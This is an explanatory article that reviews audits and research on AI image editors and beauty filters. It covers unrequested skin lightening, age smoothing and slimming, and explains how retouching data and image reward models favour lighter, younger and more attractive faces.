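Light skin has also long been an ideal outside Europe. Chinese and other Asian writers praised pale, smooth skin for centuries before beauty filters existed, and in India fair skin was associated with the upper castes before colonial rule. MIT Technology Review reports Niu's observation that white Americans tend to prefer filters that make their skin more tanned, while Chinese women prefer ones that make it lighter.

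The race classifier results also hint at this. After filtering, the share of Southeast Asian faces that FairFace labelled White rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, while the share it labelled East Asian rose from 20.2% to 29.7%. Strong blurring accounted for less than half of the second increase. If the filters moved these faces towards a lighter-skinned group, it was more often East Asian than White.

"Eurocentric" is a fair description of lighter eyes and perhaps of narrow, high-bridged noses. Colorism is the better term for skin lightening, because it means a preference for lighter skin over darker, including within one ethnic group, and doesn't assume where the preference came from. The choice of term affects how researchers design audits. A test that counted only how many faces had become "White" would miss a filter that made Southeast Asian women look East Asian, or one that gave every woman the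 same lips.

### Filters that users did not choose

In 2021 some people on TikTok found that the app was altering their faces even though they hadn't picked a filter. Dazed's *TikTokers claim the app added a beauty filter without their permission* quotes a user who said the beauty filter was not on and added, "I don't know how to turn this off." Others checked by passing a hand in front of their face, which could interrupt the effect and show the face unaltered. Some saw no difference, while others found that the app had changed their face or skin.

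MIT Technology Review, which broke the story, asked TikTok about the effect, and it seems to have stopped two days later. TikTok acknowledged a problem. The reporting doesn't establish how many people were affected or whether the company had switched the filter on deliberately. PetaPixel's *TikToker Notices Something Strange About Her Face in the App’s Camera* (2023) describes a later complaint about automatic retouching, which the user was able to turn off in the settings once she noticed it.

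Retouching by default is common in China. The cameras in Douyin and in WeChat, the country's most popular social media app, apply beauty filters unless the user changes the setting, says Niu in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *TikTok Added Beauty Filters to Videos Without Telling Users*.

In 2021, TikTok users could detect the filter by waving a hand in front of their face. Bold Glamour, in 2023, stayed in place even when a hand covered part of the face.

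## What do image models change in a portrait without being asked?

Instruction-guided editors sometimes retouch a face when asked for something else. In Marie Claire's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking. At First I Laughed It Off*, the journalist Mischa Anouk Smith recalls that her boyfriend uploaded a photo he had taken of her in a spotted outfit to an unnamed AI platform and asked for a matching dalmatian. The edited picture included the dog, but it also showed her with a beaming smile, straight white teeth, higher cheekbones, smoother skin and tidier eyebrows. Her boyfriend hadn't noticed these changes.

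This is a single case, so Doshi's point about one roll of a die applies to it as much as to Wang's headshot. It is stronger evidence in one way, though, because a smoother face could be a fair reading of "make me look better" but not of a request for a dalmatian. Most audits of editors rely on the same logic. Researchers request an edit unrelated to skin colour, age or bone structure, then check whether any of those changed.

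### Everyday requests

*Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks* (Taesiri, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) draws on 83,000 requests from r/PhotoshopRequest, a Reddit forum where people post photos for human editors to alter. According to the appendix to the study's 2026 version, 53.5% of the requests concerned people, including their bodies and clothes. The most common action was deletion, at 32.9% of the total. Posters usually wanted a stranger or some clutter removed, but some asked for acne or wrinkles to be removed, which shows that at least some people who want retouching ask for it.

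Taesiri and colleagues give "Make this look better" as an example of a vague request, but they don't report how common such wording is.

Researchers tried 49 AI editors on a sample of 328 requests and compared the results with edits by people on a forum. The AI editors often made skin smoother and more polished when the request had not mentioned it. They also retouched pets without being asked. One editor was asked only to remove the background from a photo of a dog, but it improved the dog's face as well.

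The researchers don't say how many faces the editors smoothed. The closest measure is a score from software that predicts how attractive people will find a picture. The original photos averaged 5.32, the AI edits 5.56 and the human edits 5.18. The score covers the whole picture, so the AI edits' higher average could have come from changes to the sky rather than to skin.

When 122 people compared human and AI edits of the same photo, they preferred the human edit 66.0% of the time and the AI edit 25.8% of the time, even though the AI pictures were prettier. AI edits won 24.3% of the votes on requests about people and 32.9% on requests about animals. One likely reason is that changes to a person's face bother people more than changes to an animal. Taesiri and colleagues name distorted facial identity as the most notable of the unintended changes that counted against AI edits.

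They also show that small changes can accumulate. They asked GPT-4o to change the colour of a person's shirt, then repeatedly fed the result back in with another request about the shirt. The face drifted until it no longer looked much like the original person.

The study tested the leading editors of early 2025, and newer ones are better at keeping a face unchanged. Its requests, which came from people who wanted the edits, are more useful than its estimate of what AI can do.

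### An early test: BiasPainter

To measure how often models make changes like these, researchers need many faces and a fixed list of requests. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) built an early system for this, BiasPainter, described in *New Job, New Gender?*. They chose 54 portraits of White, Black and East Asian people, divided equally between men and women and between three age groups. They also wrote 228 short prompts about jobs, activities, objects and personality, such as "a person who is a lawyer". Ten annotators rated how closely each word was related to race, gender or age, and the researchers dropped those that scored too high.

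BiasPainter applied every prompt to every portrait, so each of the six models it tested had to produce 12,312 pictures. If a model often made people look older when the prompt called them mean, BiasPainter would record an association between age and meanness.

BiasPainter measured skin tone crudely, by removing the eyes and mouth from the face and averaging the remaining pixels without correcting for lighting. A model that moved someone into a bright office could therefore seem to have lightened their skin. The models it tested, including DALL-E 2 and early versions of Stable Diffusion, are also long out of date. But the basic design is sound, and the largest recent audit of skin lightening by image editors uses a similar one.

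### Skin lightening

Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, took 84 portraits from the FairFace collection, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. They edited each portrait with 20 prompts in each of three openly available editors (FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit), producing 5,040 pictures. Ten prompts assigned an occupation, such as chief executive, surgeon or cleaner, and ten dealt with what the researchers call vulnerability, such as using a wheelchair or needing free meals. No prompt mentioned race, skin colour or gender.

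Two model judges, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, compared each edited picture with its original. They scored the skin from 1 (much darker) to 5 (much lighter), with 3 meaning no change. By this measure, the three editors lightened the skin in 62% to 71% of their pictures. The share differed by group:

| Source portrait | Share with lighter skin |
|---|---|
| Indian and Black | 72–75% |
| East Asian | 54% |
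| White | 44% |

Some of the individual changes were large. When an editor turned a Black woman in her thirties into a chief executive, it also changed her skin from deep brown to medium tan and altered her hair texture. An Indian man in his fifties who was turned into a surgeon also ended up with much lighter skin and a narrower nose.

The overall rate is probably too high, partly because of how the researchers combined the two judges' scores. When the scores were one point apart, they averaged them and rounded halves up, so one judge could be enough to record slight lightening, while slight darkening usually needed both. If one judge saw no change (3) and the other saw slight lightening (4), the average of 3.5 became a 4, and the picture counted as lightened. If the other judge saw slight darkening (2) instead, the average of 2.5 became a 3, and the picture counted as unchanged.

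The judges' instructions also stated the race of the person in the original portrait. A model that had learned to expect lightening in pictures of Black or Indian people might be more likely to report it there. As a check, thirty people rated a sample of 500 edited pictures, with three raters for each picture. Their scores also differed significantly by the race of the person pictured, so the disparity does not come only from bias in the model judges.

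But the human raters saw much less lightening. These are the average skin scores for the same 500 pictures:

| Editor | Model judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 3.64 | 3.22 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3.59 | 3.19 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.46 | 3.18 |

Since 3 means no change, people's ratings showed roughly a third as much lightening as the models' ratings. Seo and colleagues describe the two sets of identity scores as broadly similar, which is fair for race, gender and age but overstates the similarity for skin colour. A human average of about 3.2 would result if one picture in five became slightly lighter and the rest stayed the same. Other mixtures would give the same average, so it doesn't establish how often people saw lightening, but it does suggest that "62% to 71%" overstates how often an ordinary viewer would notice it.

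Neither the judges nor the raters separated skin tone from lighting. A surgeon stands under bright lamps, and a politician addressing the public may have a spotlight on her, so some skin may look lighter only because it is better lit. That would help explain why even White people's skin became lighter in 44% of pictures. But lighting explains the gap between groups poorly, because extra exposure lightens pale skin more than dark skin and should have produced the opposite gap. A better alternative explanation is that very pale people have few lighter shades left to move to. This could account for part of the gap, but the published scores don't show how much.

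The judges also flagged a possible change of race in 14% of the pictures of Indian people and 1% of those of White people. FLUX.2-dev had the highest overall rate, at 13.4%, followed by Qwen's editor at 9.2% and Step1X-Edit at 8.0%. Step1X-Edit's rate was lower partly because it made little or no requested change in 21.6% of cases, compared with 3.0% for Qwen's editor. FLUX.2-dev made fewer racial changes when the researchers added a description of the person's features to the prompt, so it could evidently draw these faces more faithfully than it did by default.

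The scores for apparent age are weak evidence of age smoothing. A score of 3 again means no change, and the three editors' averages ranged from 2.89 to 3.00. But one of the 20 prompts asked the editor to make the person thirty years older, which probably raised those averages. If that prompt scored the maximum of 5, the other 19 averaged between 2.78 and 2.89, which would mean that people came out slightly younger on average when the request was for something else. The human scores imply an even smaller shift, and confirming it would require the results for each prompt.

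One of the paper's more striking results deserves less weight. In a separate experiment with 50 prompts about occupations, two of the editors produced the stereotypical gender 84% and 86% of the time. But the prompts came from a collection of sentences written to test how language models interpret pronouns, such as "The carpenter met with the teacher so that he could fix the cabinets." An editor that draws a male carpenter for this prompt may be stereotyping, or it may be following the pronoun "he".

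### Counting over-edits

Seo and colleagues tested only open editors. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) also tested commercial ones, including Google's Nano Banana, and evaluated about a million pictures. They used celebrity photos from two collections, CelebA and CelebSET, and requested four edits in a row for each photo, such as red hair, then a hat. The 169 possible edits covered hair, hats, glasses and the direction of the head.

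To count what else changed, they invented the overediting matrix. Software first describes each picture under eight headings:

- hair colour, hairstyle and hair type
- beard and moustache
- hats and glasses
- the position of the head

After an edit, the software describes the new picture in the same way. Any heading that changed without a request counts as an over-edit.

The matrix is a table with 35 rows for the kinds of edit a user can request and 35 columns for the same kinds of edit made by mistake. If a man asks for red hair and gets red hair and stubble, the number where the "red hair" row meets the "stubble" column goes up by one. After thousands of edits, each row shows which unrequested changes tend to accompany that request. For instance, several editors straightened people's hair when asked for a bob, and added a handlebar moustache when asked for mutton-chop sideburns.

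A single score for over-editing would hide these patterns, and it can miss the error altogether. In one example, an editing model changed the colour of a person's hair when asked only for a new style. A widely used scoring method that relies on a model judge still gave the result 0.8 out of 1.

This is how many over-edits each editor made per 100 requests:

| Editor | CelebA | CelebSET |
|---|---|---|
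| Nano Banana | 13.8 | 19.3 |
| Bagel-Edit | 15.7 | 20.6 |
| Flux Kontext Pro | 17.8 | 20.9 |
| SeedEdit 3.0 | not tested | 17.8 |
| Qwen-Edit | 21.6 | 27.9 |
| Flux-Dev | 64.0 | 68.4 |

Nair and colleagues summarise this as about 25 over-edits per 100 requests. That average is misleading because Flux-Dev raises it so much. Its developers optimised it for generating new pictures, and it often returned faces that looked like cartoons. Without Flux-Dev, the averages are about 17 for CelebA and 21 for CelebSET. Someone who makes five requests of a typical editor in this group should expect roughly one unrequested change to their hair, facial hair, accessories or pose.

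Some of these over-edits are probably labelling errors. The software's labels matched those of human annotators only about 80% of the time. A labelling error in only one of the two pictures would look like a change, but the same error in both would not.

The editors made more over-edits to men than to women in nearly every test. This may be partly due to the method, since two of the eight headings are about facial hair, which gives an editor more to change on a man. That can't explain why dark-skinned men got more over-edits than light-skinned men. In sessions that mixed all kinds of request, Nano Banana made 39.0 over-edits per 100 for dark-skinned men and 21.5 for light-skinned men. For Qwen-Edit, the figures were 52.1 and 31.6. The one exception was Nano Banana's handling of hats and glasses, where dark-skinned women had the most over-edits, at 50.3 per 100.

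Most tests also found more over-edits to older faces than to younger ones. The CelebSET result alone would be weak, because its older group consists of 41 photos of eight people, but the finding is more credible because CelebA, with 116 older people, gave a similar result. The finding is also indirectly relevant to age smoothing. Brown hair was one of the most common unrequested additions, for example when someone had asked for a bob, and it would make a person with grey hair look younger. The list of common patterns gives only the new colour, so it isn't clear how often grey hair was turned brown.

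Nair and colleagues separately measured how well the editors preserved identity, using a face-recognition network. For most editors, the similarity score over a session was on average 22% to 33% lower than for the original photo. Turning the head usually lowered the score most, understandably, since a face looks different from the side. But even requests about hair lowered Nano Banana's score by 17% on one collection and 23% on the other. These networks are meant to recognise people after a haircut, so the drop suggests that the faces changed too.

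Qwen-Edit preserved women's identity less well than men's in all four CelebSET tests, and Flux-Dev did worst with dark-skinned people. Private individuals might fare worse than any of these groups, because the models may have been trained on many pictures of the celebrities and very few of anyone else.

### Faces generated from text

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, also studied what image models draw when they aren't given a photo. They generated 5,984 pictures of people with two open models. Their prompts named a gender and usually a feature that people associate with beauty or ugliness, such as wrinkles, a straight nose or large ears. Sixty women and non-binary people in the UK, aged 20 to 35, then rated 1,200 of the pictures.

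The raters assessed 1,200 of the 5,984 pictures. They put 86.5% of the people in those pictures in the lighter half of the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, including 45.2% in its lightest type, and judged 74% to be between 18 and 34.

The models seemed less likely to draw some features, even when the prompt named them. A prompt for a woman with narrow lips produced women with fuller lips, and some of the men who were supposed to have "deep wrinkles" had no visible wrinkles. These examples suggest that the models leave out unflattering features, but the ratings don't show that they do so in general, since pictures of women with supposedly negative features matched their prompts better than pictures in several of the other groups.

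Many of those prompts mentioned beauty, so they can't show what a model draws when the prompt doesn't mention it. Balestri used four much plainer prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", to generate 3,200 portraits with Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Software classified 96.4% of the people as White. The average apparent age was 26.5 in Nano Banana's portraits and 31.7 in OpenAI's.

Both models defaulted to young White adults, but they differed in gender and skin tone. Nano Banana drew women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's model drew men 70.6% of the time. OpenAI's model also drew paler people, with nearly 90% in the two lightest Fitzpatrick skin types.

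This default is only weak evidence that an editor will push everyone's face the same way. A generator given only the words "a person" has to fill in the skin, age and nose, and it uses the most likely ones. An editor starts with a photo that already shows them. If the editor's default simply overrode the photo, nearly every portrait would come back as a White person of about thirty. In Seo and colleagues' audit, the judges flagged a possible change of race in only 8% to 13% of pictures. The comparison is rough because they tested different models from Balestri, but the difference is very large.

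Editing also differs from generation in that a single edit can be wrong, because it can misrepresent a real person. A generated picture of a young White woman is fine on its own, and the bias appears only when a model draws young White women hundreds of times.

Generated faces are still a useful clue to what kinds of changes an editing model may make when the photo and the request leave details open, but they are little help in predicting how large those changes will be.

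### How much of this applies to "make me look better"?

None of these editing audits measured what happens when a person uploads a portrait and asks only to look better. Seo and colleagues came closest with a prompt to style the person as a professional fashion model with a "polished and visually refined appearance", but that prompt also asks for a role, with the clothes, pose and studio lighting that go with it. Their other prompts, such as one for an airport security supervisor, were further from a simple request to look better.

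Nair and colleagues left out most of the changes that matter here. They excluded edits to the jaw and nose because these affect identity, and makeup because the colour of the light can hide it. Their software also had no category for skin colour, wrinkles or the shape of the face. If the 52-year-old woman with the dim selfie had asked one of these editors for a hat, she could have received it along with lighter skin, a narrower jaw and no wrinkles, and the overediting matrix would still have recorded a perfect edit.

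The evidence on editors is uneven. It is strongest for skin lightening, where an audit used human raters, who confirmed that the effect is greater for some groups than others. The evidence for age smoothing consists of observations of smoother skin and a slight shift in one set of age scores. The evidence for facial slimming comes almost entirely from individual cases, such as the Indian surgeon's nose. Smith's cheekbones moved up, which may not count as slimming.

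Only a direct test would show how the bare request compares with these. It could produce higher rates than any of them, because asking to look better gives an editor a reason to change the face, which asking for a dalmatian does not. But there might be less accidental change, because a simple retouch doesn't need the new setting and light that usually come with a new job.

Such a test would also have to define a mistake differently. Any change to the nose is an error when the request is for a hat, but when the request is to look better, it is an error only if the person in the photo didn't want it. The auditor would therefore have to ask the people in the photos or decide in advance which changes a vague request can justify.

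All of these audits also tested models older than GPT Image 2.5, which OpenAI released on 8 September 2026. PhotoWorkout's *We Ran OpenAI’s New Image Model on Real Photos* describes editing as the new model's main improvement, with faces that stay stable over repeated changes. It should be able to add a dalmatian to a portrait without changing the owner's cheekbones. Better preservation may not help the woman with the dim selfie, because she seems to be asking the model to change her face.

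## Why do models treat lighter, slimmer and younger as better?

How an editor changes the woman's face depends largely on its training. Developers first train it on portraits from before and after retouching, from which it mostly learns to smooth skin. Many then tune it to score well with a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which image people will prefer. Reward models tend to give higher scores to slimmer and younger faces, and some give higher scores to White people, but there is only indirect evidence that they favor lighter skin in itself.

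### Learning from retouched portraits

StepFun divided the training data for its image-editing model into 11 kinds of task, including "Portrait Editing and Beautification". According to *Step1X-Edit*, some of the portrait pairs were already public. For the rest, StepFun invited human editors to beautify portraits it had collected. People then checked every pair.

Each training example consists of an original photo, an instruction and an edited photo. The developers add noise to the edited photo, and the model learns to remove it with the original and the instruction as guides. Zang and colleagues give the usual measure of error:

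loss = average of |ε − ε̂(z, t, c)|²

Here ε is the noise that the developers added and ε̂ is the model's estimate of it. The estimate depends on the noisy picture z, the amount of noise t and the guides c. StepFun used a close variant of this formula and no other training signal. The loss is low when the model can reproduce the retouchers' edits, and it doesn't measure whether the people in the photos would have wanted them.

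Training can turn a vague request into a standard set of edits. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 training examples carry the instruction "make her look better", and the retouchers smoothed the skin in 900 and changed only the lighting in 50. Given a new portrait and the same words, the model will smooth the skin about nine times in ten. It can learn to treat dim photos differently from bright ones because the difference is visible, but a photo doesn't show whether a woman likes her wrinkles.

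Zang and colleagues explain that developers rely on real examples and human annotators for portraits because standards of beauty vary so much. Somebody therefore probably found each result attractive, but that person was usually a retoucher or an annotator, not the person in the photo.

*ScaleEdit-12M* automated the process. A language model writes a request based on each portrait, and the developers' instructions give it three examples of beautification: smoothing skin, brightening eyes and refining facial features. The developers prefer wording like "soften facial skin texture" to anything vaguer, which is understandable because a checker can tell whether an edit softened the skin but not whether it made the person look nicer. They also warn against unrealistic changes that distort a person's identity or facial geometry, which should rule out more drastic slimming.

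The resulting recipe allows some variation. In a sample of 10,000 beautification requests, the most common edit target accounted for 10.6% and the ten most common for 31.7%. For requests to change an object's colour, the ten most common accounted for 55.5%. One of the model requests for beautification is to reduce the harsh shadows on a man's face, which is an edit to the photograph.

Other AI editors, including StepFun's, then carried out the requests. StepFun's editor had learned from retouchers, so their taste could pass into the new dataset and into any editor trained on it.

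A model judge decided which results to keep. Its definition of beautification includes smoothing skin, whitening teeth, improving symmetry and "enhancing general attractiveness". A change of pose or expression gets full marks for consistency only if the face, hairstyle and skin tone stay the same, whereas beautification only requires retouching that looks natural and uniform. The judge is supposed to mark down unintended changes in both cases, but the beautification rules don't specify whether lighter skin is one. Uniformly lightening a woman's face could therefore pass more easily if the request was to beautify her than if it was to make her smile.

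These two datasets help explain why editors smooth skin, which is part of age smoothing. The training list described at the start, which includes "Small Face" and "Slim Nose", helps explain facial slimming. None of this material includes lighter skin as a goal.

### What people reward when they judge a picture

To build a reward model, developers show people several pictures, record which ones they prefer and train a model to predict those preferences. Developers can then use the model's scores to select training data, tune an image generator or compare finished products. The score is meant to reflect the quality of the picture and how well it matches the request. If the people choosing prefer pictures of good-looking people, the score will reflect that too.

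*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) tested whether people rank pictures of attractive faces higher. The study recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone also rated how attractive each face was, from 0 to 100.

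The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set. Neither contained AI errors, so participants judging fidelity had little reason to favour the better-looking person. They tended to do so anyway (p = 0.0018), and did the same when judging aesthetics (p = 0.0006). However, they rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so putting a face first may have made some of them rate it more generously. The p-values also don't show how large the tendency is.

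A simulation gives a rough idea of how much attractive faces can raise a model's rating. Public leaderboards such as LMArena ask visitors to choose between pictures from two models and convert the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' choices to simulate a contest between attractive AI-generated faces (average attractiveness rating 67.9) and less attractive real ones (34.1). The AI faces finished 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. When the real faces were the more attractive ones, though by a smaller margin (63.5 against 53.7), they led by 12 points.

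The researchers chose these match-ups to bring out the effect, so the simulation shows that a leaderboard could go wrong in this way, but it doesn't measure how wrong any existing leaderboard is. The study also doesn't identify which features made the faces attractive.

### Which features raise the score

To find out what reward models had learned, Mannering and colleagues used software to edit 100 of the celebrity portraits. They altered 40 attributes, such as "Young", "Chubby" and "Pale Skin", one at a time and at four random strengths each, which produced 16,000 pictures. They then calculated the correlation between each reward model's score and the strength of each edit. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score rose in perfect step with the edit, 0 that there was no such relationship, and a negative number that the score tended to fall as the edit got stronger.

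The paper lists the five strongest correlations for each reward model. A dash means that the attribute was not among them.

| Reward model | Attractive | Chubby | Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | −0.58 | – |
| PickScore | 0.64 | – | 0.56 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | −0.45 | 0.37 |
| MPS | 0.49 | −0.46 | – |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | – | – |

The bias towards slimness is the most widespread. Three of the five models gave lower scores to chubbier faces, and MPS also gave lower scores to double chins (−0.35) and higher scores to pointy noses (0.49). In two models, youth is among the traits most strongly correlated with a high score.

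"Pale Skin" is not in the top five for any of the models, but that doesn't rule out a preference for pale skin. The fifth-strongest correlation for PickScore was 0.51, so pale skin could have had a correlation of 0.5 and still not made the list. For ImageReward, fifth place was 0.27, so a correlation that missed the list would have to be weaker.

The researchers ran the same test on two models that had not learned from human preferences, including CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a caption. "Attractive" was not in the top five for either model. Several of the reward models started out as CLIP, so they probably acquired the pattern when developers trained them on people's choices.

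However, the edits did not change only the intended trait. Software that makes a face look younger may also smooth the skin or sharpen the picture, and a reward model could be responding to that. Mannering and colleagues checked HPSv3 on unedited photos from two collections. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in both, which is weaker but can't be caused by editing.

They also fitted a lasso regression to the real celebrity photos. It predicts the score from all 40 attributes and drops the less useful ones as a penalty increases. "Attractive" stayed in until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next attribute, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25. Neither "Young" nor "Chubby" was among the last five attributes left. HPSv3 may therefore give higher scores to young and slim faces mainly because people tend to find them attractive. The regression can't establish that, since a lasso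 often keeps only one of several overlapping attributes.

Reward models can score a more attractive face higher even when the image quality is worse. In one example, the researchers generated an attractive face with Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and a less attractive version of it with OpenAI's GPT Image 2 (2026). The older picture had misshapen irises and unnatural teeth, but four reward models all scored it higher.

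### Tuning a generator to raise the score

Mannering and colleagues tested how tuning a generator with these scores changes the faces it draws, which correlations alone can't show. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a small face generator with PickScore. In both cases, the faces became more attractive according to a model trained on people's ratings. Part of that increase may be due to fewer drawing errors, since malformed faces are rarely attractive.

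Fewer errors would not explain why the faces also became noticeably younger and more often female. With PickScore, the generator also often turned people who were not White into White people. The paper lists lighter skin as part of the overall shift, but the researchers measured this with a race classifier, not by skin colour.

These results are good evidence that tuning makes faces younger. They don't show whether it makes faces slimmer, because neither test measured face width or apparent weight.

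### Optimising the noise

Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the generator. Since the picture depends partly on the random noise that the generator starts from, a method called ReNO searches for noise that leads to a high score. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, state its goal as:

ε* = arg max R(G(ε, p), p)

G(ε, p) is the picture that the generator draws from noise ε and prompt p, and R is the reward model's score for that picture and prompt. ε* is the noise that gives the highest score. ReNO approaches it by repeating this update:

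new ε = ε + η∇[K(ε) + λR(G(ε, p), p)]

One update works as follows.

1. The generator draws a picture from the current noise.
2. The reward model scores it. The number λ sets how much the score counts.
3. A second term, K, is added to keep the noise similar to ordinary random noise.
4. The computer works out the gradient ∇, the direction in which a small change to the noise would raise the total fastest.
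5. It moves the noise in that direction by an amount that depends on η.

Abdel Magid and colleagues repeated this 100 times for each picture. The generator itself stayed the same throughout.

The researchers wanted to know whether optimising the noise would change a person's race when the prompt didn't mention it. They first tried to find noise that produced each of 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation, such as an Asian woman doctor when the prompt asked only for a doctor. They then optimised the noise and used software to classify the person's race before and after, by comparing each picture with portraits of people who had stated their own race.

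With both ImageReward and HPS, more than 80% of the images of Black people were classified as White afterwards. Of all the people who were not classified as White at the start, 76.1% were classified as White afterwards with ImageReward, 89.2% with HPS and 36.2% with CLIP. People classified as White at the start nearly always stayed in that category.

These percentages may exaggerate the reward models' influence. The researchers had to search for the starting noise because image generators tend to draw a narrow range of people when the prompt is neutral. If a generator usually draws White doctors, almost any change to the noise could make it draw a White doctor again.

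Two further tests suggest that this is not the whole explanation. When the researchers lowered the score instead of raising it, Black, Latino and Asian people kept their original classification more often. With HPS and ImageReward, some of the other faces were reclassified as Black. The researchers also scored existing sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race and gender, without optimising them. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average, even when the caption called the person "dishonest".

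This is evidence of a preference for White people, so it is indirect evidence of a preference for lighter skin. Abdel Magid and colleagues considered measuring skin tone but found the estimates too sensitive to lighting and shading. They didn't measure slimness or age.

Reward models don't all push faces in the same direction. When Mannering and colleagues used ReNO with HPSv2.1 on 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. But Abdel Magid and colleagues found that ImageReward turned more than 39% of women into men. PickScore tended to sexualise people, raising the share of pictures a filter flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

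Optimisation can even override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues asked a generator called PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face". The results had an average attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 rounds of ReNO with HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87, although HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward pictures that match the prompt.

Reward models are unlikely to be the only cause of skin lightening in editors. StepFun trained the original version of its editor without a reward model, yet the human raters in Seo and colleagues' audit saw about as much lightening from it as from the other two editors. But StepFun built its editor on an existing image generator, which may have brought biases of its own.

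### Correcting the score

Mannering and colleagues propose adjusting a reward model's scores after the fact. Their correction is simple:

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

S is the original score, A is a software estimate of the face's attractiveness, and Ŝ is the corrected score. With invented values of −2 for β₀ and 1 for β₁, a face with attractiveness 0.9 drops from 10 to 9.2. A face with attractiveness 0.3 rises from 9 to 9.4, so the less attractive face now scores higher.

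To choose β₀ and β₁, the researchers minimise this loss:

loss = |S − Ŝ|² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals, so they still contain useful information about quality. I(A; Ŝ) is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. It is zero when the two are independent. The weight λ sets the balance between keeping the scores close to the originals and reducing their dependence on attractiveness.

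The researchers tested the correction on 10,000 pictures from each of five generators, using 1,000 to choose the values and 9,000 to check the result. These are the correlations between attractiveness and score, before and after:

| Reward model | FLUX.2 | LongCat-Image | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.24 → 0.03 | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.08 | 0.25 → 0.11 |
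| HPSv2.1 | 0.10 → −0.01 | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| HPSv3 | 0.09 → −0.01 | 0.25 → 0.11 | 0.35 → 0.09 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.04 |
| MPS | 0.07 → 0.00 | 0.21 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.02 | 0.31 → 0.00 |

The correction works on the scores, but the researchers didn't tune a generator with the corrected scores, so we don't yet know whether the faces would stop getting younger. The correction also inherits any bias in the software that estimates attractiveness.

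The correction has a more basic limitation for someone who wants to look better. The researchers want attractiveness to affect the score only when the prompt asks for it. "Make me look better" arguably does, so a developer who followed this principle might switch the correction off for that request.

Changing the question that raters answer would deal with the problem earlier. In the rater study, attractiveness influenced rankings less when people judged fidelity than when they judged aesthetics (p = 0.028), though it still had some effect. The existing reward models fit this pattern. PickScore is based on choices from a website that told people to click the image they preferred. ImageReward's annotators had instructions about fidelity, harmlessness and how well the picture matched the text, and its scores have the weakest link with attractiveness of the five models. When Mannering and colleagues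 gave ImageReward a detailed caption for each picture, the link disappeared.

But ImageReward is also one of the two models that turned most Black people White in the other study. Removing a preference for attractive faces evidently doesn't always remove a preference for White ones, so developers would have to test for each separately.

### Rewarding a retouch that keeps the face

In *BeautyGRPO*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead built a reward model specifically for retouching. They collected 10,000 pairs of retouched portraits and had AI models compare each pair on skin smoothing, blemish removal, texture, clarity and identity preservation. Human annotators checked the judgements, and senior experts settled disagreements. Yang and colleagues count moles, pores and natural skin texture as part of a person's identity and acne as something to remove, which is close to the distinction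 between lasting and passing features.

They then tuned an editor with the reward model. The editor produces several versions of a portrait, and each version gets a relative score:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes versions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Including identity in the reward was not enough to protect it. These are the average face-recognition similarities between original and edited portraits on one of the two test sets:

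| Editor | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.973 |
| Standard tuning with the new reward model | 0.882 |
| BeautyGRPO, with the same reward model | 0.952 |
| Nano Banana | 0.889 |

Standard tuning adds random noise so that the editor tries different versions, and the noise built up until it damaged the faces. BeautyGRPO adds a restraint that pulls each version back towards a highly rated retouched portrait. Since both methods used the same reward model, the restraint must account for most of the recovery from 0.882 to 0.952.

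A hundred people looked at 20 portraits, each retouched by five methods, and chose BeautyGRPO's version 63.25% of the time. The runner-up was chosen 12% of the time. However, people could only choose among retouched versions, so their choices don't show whether they thought the person needed retouching.

BeautyGRPO would address some of the three tendencies better than others. It rewards preserving a person's identity, which should discourage obvious slimming. But none of its five criteria covers skin colour, and skin colour hardly affects face-recognition scores, so lightening could go unnoticed. The system also rewards skin smoothing, which can make people look younger.

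### Open models and commercial ones

The experiments that tuned or optimised generators all used open models, some of them old or small. Preference tuning is also common among newer open models. Mannering and colleagues checked the documentation for the 18 models on LMArena's open text-to-image leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had gone through some form of preference tuning, three had not, and the documentation for the other five was unclear. The ten may not have used reward models with the same biases.

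Editing a face also differs from generating one. The reward models in both bias studies score a picture against a text prompt, without reference to an original photo. A reward model for editing can compare the edited picture with the original and give a lower score if the jaw is narrower. Yang and colleagues mention several such models and criticise them for missing fine details of retouching. Neither bias study tested these models for preferences about weight, age or race.

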